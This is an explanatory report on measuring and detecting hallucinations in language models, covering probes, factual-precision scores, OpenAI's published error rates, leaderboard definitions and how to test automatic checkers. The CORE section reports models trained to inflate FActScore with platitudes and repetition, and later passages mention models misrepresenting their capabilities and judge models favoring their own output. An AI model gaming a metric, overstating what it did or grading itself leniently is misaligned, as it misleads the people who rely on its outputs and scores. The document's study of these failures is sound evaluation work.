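The detectors gave their highest scores to the group of answers in which the model had expressed doubt, where a reader may need a warning least. They missed half of the errors that persisted when the model could say it didn't know. Those errors are the most dangerous for a reader because the model's wording gives no sign of them.

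Kim and colleagues treat the high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure, since they don't count such responses as hallucinations. That may be too harsh. A question falls into this group if the model expresses doubt on even one of its variations, but the detectors received only the original question. The model may have answered that one with a confident guess, in which case a high score was a useful warning. The 50.4% figure also calls for caution because it concerns only 4% of the errors, and the seven detectors' results varied widely.

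Methods that use the model's expressions of doubt were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use internal signals were the best at finding persistent errors. This fits the idea that activations can contain signs of an error that never appear in the text. But only four methods used internal signals, and two of those also used another type of signal.

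Finding an error was also easier than correcting it. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of recoverable errors but less than 4% of persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors. That is still low, but it shows why a suspicious claim needs evidence and not just another attempt by the same model.

The study tested only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions without source documents. Larger models may make a different mix of errors, and the results may not apply to claims in a long report.

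### Whether a probe works on new subjects and models

A probe is only useful if it works on text unlike its training examples. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes transferred well to some new material. With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe with adapters scored 0.91 on medical questions it had not seen in training, about the same as on the original type of question. It scored 0.88 on mathematics problems, although it was trained on examples about names and facts.

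The length of the training examples mattered more. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long ones. Short answers take much less work to label, but training on them doesn't teach a probe to handle a page that mixes true and false details.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report much worse transfer. Earlier research had found that the activity of less than 0.1% of the neurons in the relevant parts of a model predicted wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a detector on such neurons for each of six subjects and tested it on all six. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average discrimination score was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others, not far above chance.

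That result may exaggerate the problem for someone checking facts. The six subjects included tasks such as judging whether financial news was positive, deciding whether an action was moral and finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer to one of these isn't much like an invented date, so a detector could fail because the task changed and not just because the subject did. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on medical responses that were still detailed factual prose.

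But similar tasks don't guarantee transfer either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the RAGTruth dataset and tested them on HaluEval. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, a drop of 0.10 to 0.17 from their scores on RAGTruth's own summaries. Summaries were also hard for the methods Li and colleagues compared, none of which reached 0.70 on them with any of the four main models.

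Transfer between models is more encouraging. Obeso and colleagues had a second model read the first model's response and applied the probe to the second model's activations. The scores were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the second model's own responses. Someone could therefore check text from a closed model by running it through an open one. However, probes were less accurate on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognize what a larger one gets right. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well a probe would check text from the best models available now.

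### Choosing which claims to check first

Risk scores are most useful when someone can check only some of the claims. Suppose a report contains 100 names and dates, ten of which are wrong, and a probe performs as well as the best one in the table for long answers. It would flag about seven of the wrong items and nine of the correct ones. Checking those 16 items would uncover seven errors, whereas checking 16 items at random would uncover one or two. The other three errors would remain among the 84 unflagged items.

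Scores computed without outside evidence can help decide which claims to check first, if they have worked on similar text and the reader can tolerate some missed errors, but they aren't reliable enough to approve the unflagged claims. Outdated facts are a particular risk because a model may repeat one every time. Its answers would then agree perfectly, and its probabilities might not reveal the error either.

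The choice of method depends mainly on access to the model. Token probabilities are a sensible place to start when they are available. When only the model's text output is available, asking it a specific question about each important claim four or five times is usually more informative than asking how sure it is. A probe is worth the effort if someone runs an open model and has enough labeled examples of the relevant kind of text.

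Combining methods can help because they miss different errors, as Alansari and Luqman point out. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) show how to combine them without letting false alarms multiply. They first collect each method's risk scores for questions the model answers correctly. If only 9 of 999 such questions score at least as high as a new one, the new score is unusual at a level of (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. The program flags the question if at least one of its scores is unusual enough, using thresholds adjusted for the number of scores. With enough examples, this keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit, but it sets no limit on missed errors.

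The order should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A drug dose or a court citation belongs near the top of the list even if every method gives it a low risk score, while a doubtful film release date can be checked later.

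## Turning verdicts into a score

A list of verdicts is enough for an editor correcting a single response, but comparing two models, or deciding whether one is accurate enough for a job, requires a number that summarizes thousands of verdicts. The same verdicts can give very different numbers, depending on what the evaluator counts.

### One response, several scores

The evidence supports seven of the eight claims in the response about Marie Curie, so its factual precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Under whole-response grading, as in FACTS Grounding, the one error gives it a score of 0. Whole-response grading suits text that goes out unedited, such as an automatic reply about a drug dose. Factual precision is more useful if somebody will correct the text first, because it shows roughly how much there is to fix.

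A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. If the Curie response gave only her birthplace, her year of birth and the physics prize, its precision would be 1, although it would leave out more than half of what the longer version gets right. Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE and LongFact, therefore proposed a score called F1 at K, which also takes account of how much a response tells the reader. For a response with S supported claims and N unsupported ones:

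precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want, and supported claims beyond K earn no extra credit. A response with no supported claims scores 0.

With K = 10, the full Curie response has a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.78. The three-claim version has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect precision can't make up for a response with very few claims.

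The choice of K can reverse the ranking. With K = 3, the short version scores 1 and the full one 0.93. Wei and colleagues set K to 64, the median number of facts in the responses they tested, and to 178, the maximum. Recall at K also doesn't depend on which facts a response contains. A response made up of ten true claims about Curie's schooldays, with no mention of her Nobel Prizes, would score a perfect 1 at K = 10.

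Developers often report the share of responses that contain at least one error. This share depends heavily on the length of the response. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with n claims contains an error with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 8% for eight claims, 26% for 30 and 63% for 100. A model that writes long reports will therefore look worse than one that writes short paragraphs, even if their claims are equally reliable.

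Real errors tend to cluster, so the share of claims that are wrong doesn't determine the share of responses that contain an error. Suppose two models each write ten responses of ten claims. One model gets one claim wrong in every response, while the other writes nine correct responses and one in which every claim is wrong. Both get 10% of their claims wrong, but the first has errors in all of its responses and the second in only 10%.

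### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, gives both rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access extracted the claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. These were the results in August 2025, with web browsing turned on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
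|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Only the first column includes minor errors. o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per response, but only 22% of its responses had a major error, so most of its errors must have been minor or have occurred in the same responses as other errors. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by 65% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. Either number could accurately be reported as the improvement.

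gpt-5-main made fewer incorrect claims per response than GPT-4o, partly because its responses were shorter and contained fewer claims. The share of claims that were incorrect fell by 26%, while the number of incorrect claims per response fell by 38%, from about 1.0 to 0.63.

People who checked the claims independently agreed with the grading model on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grading model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. With that much disagreement, a difference of half a percentage point between two models would mean little, but the gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking is much larger.

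### How the later tests changed

OpenAI's newer results don't continue the same series. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, still used representative prompts and counted major errors in responses. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events.

Even two similar tests can be hard to compare. According to overall figures reported by the news site Aigazine, GPT-5 Thinking now had errors in 1.1% of claims, down from 4.5% four months earlier, but major errors in 7.3% of responses, up from 4.8%. If responses still averaged about 7.5 claims, 100 of them would contain only about eight incorrect claims, and nearly every incorrect claim would have to be a major error in a separate response. A likelier explanation is that the grader was extracting more claims from each response, though the prompts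 or the model may also have changed.

The same figures can also support different descriptions of progress. According to Aigazine, the share of responses with a major error fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a drop of three percentage points, or about a third. The site called the improvement a drop of roughly 30 to 40 percent, while OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

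For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI switched to conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on new ChatGPT versions of the models, used three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations flagged by users, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It now counted a response as wrong for any factual error, not just a major one. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets, so the size of an improvement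 can depend on who chose the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) went back to using only the flagged conversations. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that give the model little time to reason. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because people picked them for their errors. The selection can also favor a newer model, because if the flagged mistakes came from the older model in the comparison, the test concentrates on the older model's weak points.

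The 4.2% that OpenAI announced for Astra on its internal hallucination benchmark comes from a different test, which may not measure factual errors about the world. OpenAI lists this result under alignment and says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. Sol's 12.2% is about three times Astra's 4.2%, so the benchmark may count claims such as "I have saved your file" when the model can't save files.

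That number was also unstable. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and returned to 4.2% the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as Astra's whole score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, noted that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

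### Choices that move the score

The score can depend heavily on how we count claims that the checker can't settle. Suppose the Curie response had two more claims, about her favorite walks, and the checker found no evidence for or against either. Counting them as failures lowers factual precision to 7/10, a "hallucination rate" of 30%. Leaving them out keeps it at 7/8, a rate of 12.5%. Counting only contradictions as errors, out of all ten claims, gives a rate of 10%. Leaving out unsettled claims doesn't penalize a model for inventing details that nobody can check, while counting them as errors penalizes it for true but obscure facts. It is safest to report supported, contradicted and unsettled claims separately.

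Severity weights make a serious error count for more than a trivial one. Each claim gets a weight, and the score is the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If the year of Curie's death has a weight of 3, because the text is for a timeline, and every other claim has a weight of 1, the original response scores 7/10. If the year has a weight of 0.5, the score is 7/7.5, or 0.93. The weights should be fixed before anyone sees the verdicts, because people who know the verdicts could favor weights that produce the score they want.

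A model that refuses hard questions will usually have higher precision. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so a reader also needs to know how many prompts the model answered. Omissions are harder to score, because someone first has to list what a good response would contain. A reviewer of drug summaries could list the essential warnings and report the share each summary includes. F1 at K can't replace such a list, since any true claim counts toward K.

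Checklists favor long answers, which have more chances to match an item. OpenAI corrects for this in HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against such lists. Its standard version subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In the results OpenAI published in July, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 before the correction, with answers averaging 4,222 characters, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313. After the correction, GPT-5.5 led by 56.5 to 50.9.

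The score also depends on whether it averages over responses or pools all the claims. Suppose a model writes one response with five claims, all correct, and another with 45 claims, nine of them wrong. Averaging the two responses' error rates, 0% and 20%, gives 10%. Pooling the claims gives 9/50, or 18%. FActScore averages over responses, so short and long ones count equally.

Checking a fixed number of claims from each response, as HalluHard does with five, limits the amount of checking and stops long responses from dominating the total. It can still give a fair estimate of the share of wrong claims, but it misses many of the responses that contain an error. If one claim in a 30-claim response is wrong, a random sample of five will include it only one time in six.

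### Obvious and repeated claims

A model can also get a high score by writing things nobody would dispute. A response made up of ten paraphrases of "Marie Curie was a scientist" has a factual precision of 1. Unless the checker removes duplicates, its F1 at K = 10 is also 1, compared with 0.78 for the real response.

To test how far this can go, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *CORE*) trained Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2 to answer requests for biographies with obvious statements or repetition. They then scored the answers with FActScore, with and without a filter called Core.

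| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 writing platitudes easily outscored Mistral writing normal biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model needs to know at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues put false statements into biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the damaged versions outscored the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

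Core runs after the text is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It compares each claim with a short list of statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". An entailment model estimates the probability p of the claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is −log p, so a surprising claim weighs more than a predictable one. Core drops claims that follow directly from the list, then selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. The splitting step may produce claims that the original text doesn't support, so Core also limits how many of these it selects.

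In the Curie response, the filter should remove the two claims that merely state that she won each prize, because more detailed claims already imply them. Six claims remain, five of them supported, so factual precision falls from 0.875 to 0.83. The original score was slightly too high because it counted both prizes twice.

Ordinary writing also contains some obvious and overlapping claims, so honest responses lose points too. When Jiang and colleagues added the Core filter to SAFE, the score for Mistral's normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Scores with and without the filter therefore aren't comparable. The researchers also trained the models in this study to cheat, so the study doesn't show that commercial models do the same. But developers have trained models to score well on FActScore and similar measures, and such training could encourage safe, empty statements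 without anyone intending it.

### True claims that make a false biography

A response can also be false as a whole even when every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley, written by Llama 2 13B, which states that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. One Dick Hanley, a swimmer, was born in 1936, and another, known from American football, died in 1970. FActScore finds support for each claim on one man's page or the other's and gives the biography 100%, although no such person existed.

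To repair the score, Chiang and Lee group the claims before checking them. Two claims belong together if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person. The checker finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. D-FActScore is still the share of supported claims, but when a group mixes facts about the two Hanleys, only those supported by the chosen page count.

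The researchers collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person, and gave each model passages that could concern several of them. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama and Tulu swap places in the ranking because Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at not mixing up different people. All three models are obsolete, and the names were chosen to cause confusion, so the size of the drop can't be generalized to ordinary biographies. The change in order matters more because it shows that a score can give a higher rank to the model that misleads readers more often.

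An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order, but its scores were too high, with Llama at 86.4%. D-FActScore also fixes only part of the problem. Chiang and Lee point out that it still misses a false causal link between two true facts.

### Why leaderboards disagree

Hallucination rates published for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on in the second half of 2025 included 4.5%, 40% and 81%. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of claims in ChatGPT traffic were incorrect and that 40% of answers on SimpleQA were wrong without web access. The 81% figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis.

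Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Models get no search tool, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The hallucination rate is then

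i / (p + i + a)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, not how often its answers are wrong overall. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. It got 81% of the other 61% wrong, which is about 49% of all the questions.

The difference can change which model looks better. The SimpleQA results in OpenAI's GPT-5 card include accuracy as well as errors, so the rate can be worked out in three ways from the same answers:

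| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o3 | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 76% | 99% |

OpenAI uses the first definition for SimpleQA, and the last one matches AA-Omniscience. By both, gpt-5-thinking-mini looks more reliable than gpt-5-thinking because it declined to answer about half of the questions, but when it did answer, it was wrong more often. The middle column is more useful to a user deciding whether to believe an answer, and the last column to a developer who wants to know whether a model will admit ignorance. The 100% for o3 means only that it never abstained, and more than half of its answers were correct.

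Jackson and colleagues report the same pattern on their own questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Haiku was much better at declining to answer, but the answers it did give were no more trustworthy. Excluding partially correct answers, roughly 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

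The main score on AA-Omniscience, the Omniscience Index, is meant to balance the two. It subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. Each error therefore carries a penalty of 1 point, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A program that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

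Even with a shared formula, leaderboards would differ because they test models on different tasks. ChatGPT users often ask about well-documented subjects, and the model can search. AA-Omniscience keeps questions that are difficult for leading models, and HalluHard also requires citations. Models from three companies led in AA-Omniscience's six fields, so the model with the best overall score may not be the best for legal questions.

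### What to report with a hallucination rate

A percentage is of little use unless the reader knows its unit (claims, answers or whole responses) and the group it is a percentage of. The reader also needs to know what counted as an error, and how minor errors, unsettled claims and refusals were counted. It is equally important to know where the prompts came from, particularly whether they were chosen because an earlier model had failed on them, as well as the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, and whether it could search.

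The report should also name the checker and the evidence it used, and give the checker's agreement with human judges. It should include the number of prompts and claims, because small tests are noisy. If a checker finds five errors in 500 independent claims, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Claims from the same response aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is usually greater.

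Most of this fits in a short paragraph. An invented example might read:

> We randomly sampled 500 prompts from last month's customer questions. The model, with web search on, answered 470 and declined 30. After removing duplicates, we checked all 4,700 claims in its answers against our product manuals. The manuals contradicted 94 claims (2%) and did not settle another 235 (5%). Of the 470 answers, 61 (13%, plus or minus 3 points) contained at least one contradicted claim. On a sample of 200 claims, the checker agreed with two staff reviewers 91% of the time.

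Readers who prefer a different definition can calculate most of the other rates from these counts, including the share of claims the manuals supported (93%) and the average number of contradicted claims per answer (0.2).

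## Testing whether the checker can be trusted

If a checker gives wrong verdicts, its score will be wrong too, so anyone who plans to rely on a checker should first measure how often it errs. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for testing it on the kind of text it will be used to check. MiniCheck, for example, did well on average but little better than guessing on the difficult summaries in FaithBench.

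### Labeling a sample by hand

The test starts with a random sample of responses from the intended use, such as answers to last month's customer questions. People list the claims in these responses by hand, because the checker's extraction step may miss some. In its designers' test, the claim extractor Claimify covered 87.6% of the verifiable content. If a checker with that coverage catches 80% of the false claims it extracts, and the omitted claims are false as often as the extracted ones, it catches about 70% of all the false claims (0.876 × 0.8).

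Two people then label each claim from the evidence, working separately and without seeing the checker's verdicts. They should compare labels before discussing them, because discussion hides how often they disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when false claims are rare. If two people each picked 5% of the claims at random and called them false, they would still agree on 90.5% of all claims (0.95² + 0.05²). If their real labels agree 95% of the time, κ is therefore only (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of 0.81, which is strong, between two people who labeled 300 short answers. A low κ often means that the instructions are unclear, for example about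 reasonable inferences. In that case, rewriting the instructions and labeling a new sample is better than testing a checker against unreliable labels.

A random sample may contain too few false claims to measure the checker's catch rate precisely. If 20 of 400 claims are false (5%) and the checker flags 16 of them, its measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

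Reviewers can find more false claims for the same effort by labeling a larger share of flagged claims than of accepted ones. Suppose the checker flags 135 of 1,000 claims. Reviewers label all 135, mixed with a random 200 of the 865 accepted claims so that nobody can tell which were flagged. They find 40 false claims among the flagged ones and two among the accepted ones. That suggests the checker missed about nine false claims (2/200 × 865) and caught 40 of 49, or 82%. The estimate is rough, because finding two in 200 is consistent with anywhere from 2 to about 28 missed claims.

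Another option is to create false claims by changing one detail in true ones. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) did this with 2,000 statements about videos. A detector gets credit only if it accepts the true version and rejects the altered one, so accepting everything scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. The best of four specialized detectors scored 34.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 83.6%. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than models' own errors, so a checker that passes such a test should still be tested on real responses.

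### What the summary scores hide

At a given setting, a checker has a catch rate, the share of false claims it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of true claims it flags. Accuracy can't replace these two rates. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a program that accepts everything is right 95% of the time. A far more useful checker that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones is right only 89.5% of the time.

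Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because true and false claims count equally, however rare the false ones are. The program that accepts everything gets 50%, and the checker gets 85%. But checkers that behave very differently can have the same balanced accuracy, as three invented ones show on the same 1,000 claims:

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | False claims caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
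|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 85% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 96% | 26% | 85% | 48 | 247 | 16% |
| 72% | 2% | 85% | 36 | 19 | 65% |

A publisher worried about a libel suit might accept 247 false alarms to catch 48 errors, but an editor with only an hour would get more from the checker in the last row.

The discrimination score used in earlier sections is the chance that a false claim gets a higher risk score than a true one. It is usually called AUROC, for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold for flagging a claim.

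AUROC therefore measures how well a detector ranks claims, not how well it works at a chosen threshold. A detector that gives every false claim a risk of 0.02 and every true claim 0.01 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

Neither score accounts for the hallucination rate, which differed by a factor of 37 across three subject areas in Cherif's study of small models. Pooling subjects with such different rates can also inflate AUROC, because a detector that merely recognizes the error-prone subject will give most answers in that subject a higher risk score.

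### Why checking gets harder as models improve

The checker in the first row of the table flags 135 of the 1,000 claims, and only 40 of those flags are right. Someone who reports the flagged share as the hallucination rate will publish 13.5%, although the true rate is 5%.

It is possible to recover the true rate from the flagged share. Let e be the true share of false claims, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. The flagged share q consists of the false claims that the checker catches and the true claims that it wrongly flags:

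q = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Rearranging gives q − f = e × (c − f), and therefore

e = (q − f) / (c − f)

Here that is (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.035/0.70, or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It corrects only the total, so a reader still can't tell which 40 of the 135 flags are correct.

Suppose a better model makes only 10 false claims in 1,000. The same checker catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 true claims, so only 8 of its 107 flags are right. A reviewer who used to find a real error in every three or four flags now finds one in about every 13. For 30% of the flags to still be right, the checker's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.9%.

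The uncorrected score also hides most of the model's progress. The true error rate fell by 80%, from 5% to 1%, but the flagged share fell only from 13.5% to 10.7%.

The correction still gives the right answer, (0.107 − 0.10)/0.70 = 1%, but it now depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If that rate is really 9%, the true error rate is about 2.4%. A false-alarm rate of 11% would give a negative error rate, which is impossible. To know the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 3,500 true claims.

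The catch rate may also change, because a better model's remaining errors are likely to be subtler. A checker that caught 80% of the old model's errors might catch only half of the new one's. It would then flag 104 claims, and correcting that count with the old catch rate would give an error rate of 0.6% instead of the true 1%. A checker therefore needs to be tested again whenever the model it checks changes.

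### Wrong answers in the answer key

Labeling by hand is slow, so researchers often test detectors on answers labeled by a program. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how misleading this can be. A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE overlap with a short reference answer is below 0.3. The paper tested six detectors on answers from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first using this rule's labels and then using labels from GPT-4o mini as a judge.

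Perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, had the largest drop. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to real Google queries. (The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.) The average scores of all six detectors fell on Mistral's answers, but on Llama's, three fell and three rose, so word overlap doesn't inflate every detector's score equally.

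Much of the problem comes from length. Only a small fraction of a long answer's words appear in a short reference, so Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold whether or not they were correct. A detector that reacts only to length will therefore match the labels well. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which changed none of the facts, raised AUROC on the Google queries from 0.852 to 0.964.

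Answer length was still informative with the better labels, since wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included a few example answers, the average length of several Mistral answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. A new detector should at least outperform answer length.

GPT-4o mini's labels weren't perfect either. Three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers and found that 74% of the answers GPT-4o mini had labeled as hallucinations really were wrong, compared with 40% of those the ROUGE rule had labeled. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the sample to include many on which the two methods disagreed. The researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations, although a refusal doesn't assert anything false.

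A strong judge can also produce bad labels if it is told to check the wrong thing. Suppose the reference answer to a question about Marie Curie's birthplace is "Warsaw", and a model replies that she was born in Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire. The addition is true but isn't in the reference. A judge that checks faithfulness to the reference will flag it, while one that checks factuality should not.

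Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the checker's prompt matters, using 900 answers from three small models. A person had labeled each answer for factual correctness. When GPT-5.4 judged the answers with a prompt based on faithfulness, it wrongly flagged 144 of one model's 147 correct answers, and its agreement with the human labels (κ) was 0.02. With a prompt that distinguished missing information from contradictions, it wrongly flagged 40, and κ rose to 0.62. On the other two models' answers, κ rose from 0.31 to 0.78 and from 0.24 to 0.77.

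Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, with a κ of 0.69 to 0.74 on the first prompt and 0.71 to 0.76 on the second. So you can't predict from a judge's general ability how it will interpret an ambiguous instruction. Llama 3 8B did worse with the better prompt on two of the three sets of answers, and on one it missed 117 of 153 hallucinations. All seven judges, including Llama, had passed a preliminary check on a few simple cases, so passing such a check is weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

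Errors in test materials are common elsewhere in AI research too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group, recently graded one AI benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

### Judges that favor their own output

A language model used as a judge may also favor its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce this preference and can make it worse. The effect may be small for some tasks. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. But stories are largely a matter of taste, so that result may not apply to checking facts.

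A judge that prefers its own output isn't always biased, because that output may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) therefore uses tasks with verifiable answers. To test a checker in the same way, people can label claims from several models, then compare how often it catches false claims from its own model family and similar ones from other families. If it misses a larger share of its own family's errors, a checker from a different developer is the safer choice. Hiding the responding model's name may help a little, but a judge could still recognize the style.

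### Finding the step that went wrong

A wrong verdict can come from any step of the check, or from the person who labeled the claim. The response about Curie could produce each kind:

| Source of the error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | A reviewer overlooks the sentence that gives her birthplace and labels it unsupported. | A second look at the evidence |
| Extraction | The extractor changes the wrong year of death, 1936, to 1934, so the checker accepts the claim. | A claim written by a person |
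| Retrieval | The search finds only pages about her daughter, so the verdict is "not enough evidence". | Evidence found by a person |
| Verdict | The checker reads that she died in 1934 but still accepts 1936. | The verdict stays wrong with a good claim and good evidence |

Reviewers can find the faulty step by replacing the checker's work with their own, one step at a time. Suppose the checker disagrees with the human labels on 60 claims. The reviewers first re-examine the labels, because people make many labeling mistakes, as the comparison of SAFE with crowd workers showed. They find that 12 of the labels were wrong.

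For the other 48, the reviewers write the claims by hand and let the program search and judge again, which corrects 14 verdicts. For the remaining 34, they also find the evidence themselves and run only the judging step, which corrects 22. The last 12 are errors of judgment, because the claim and the evidence were both good. In this example, improving the search would help more than improving the judge.

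A claim with faults at two steps will count only toward the later one, so the totals are approximate. The reviewers should also run the unchanged checker again on the same claims, because a language model's verdicts can vary from run to run and a few errors may disappear without human help. Some correct verdicts are worth inspecting too, since a checker can reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence, as the first *FEVER* program often did.

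Valjakka and colleagues used a similar method to find out why their second prompt worked better. It had a new rule about missing information and was more detailed than the first. When they tested each change separately with GPT-5-mini, the new rule improved agreement with the human labels, but the added detail made no detectable difference. In another test, they kept the faithfulness prompt but removed the extra material from the answers. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which confirmed that true additions had caused many of the false alarms.

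Faults in a checker's early steps deserve attention first because later steps can't easily repair them. The checker that Rosset and colleagues built for web agents begins by writing a list of criteria for success. Early versions invented requirements that weren't in the task, and counted one mistake several times when criteria overlapped. Over 32 rounds of changes, the checker's agreement with people rose from a κ near zero to about 0.7, and better criteria accounted for roughly half of that improvement. When a checker is revised that often, some of the apparent improvement may come from fitting it to one set of labeled claims, so the final test should use a separate set.

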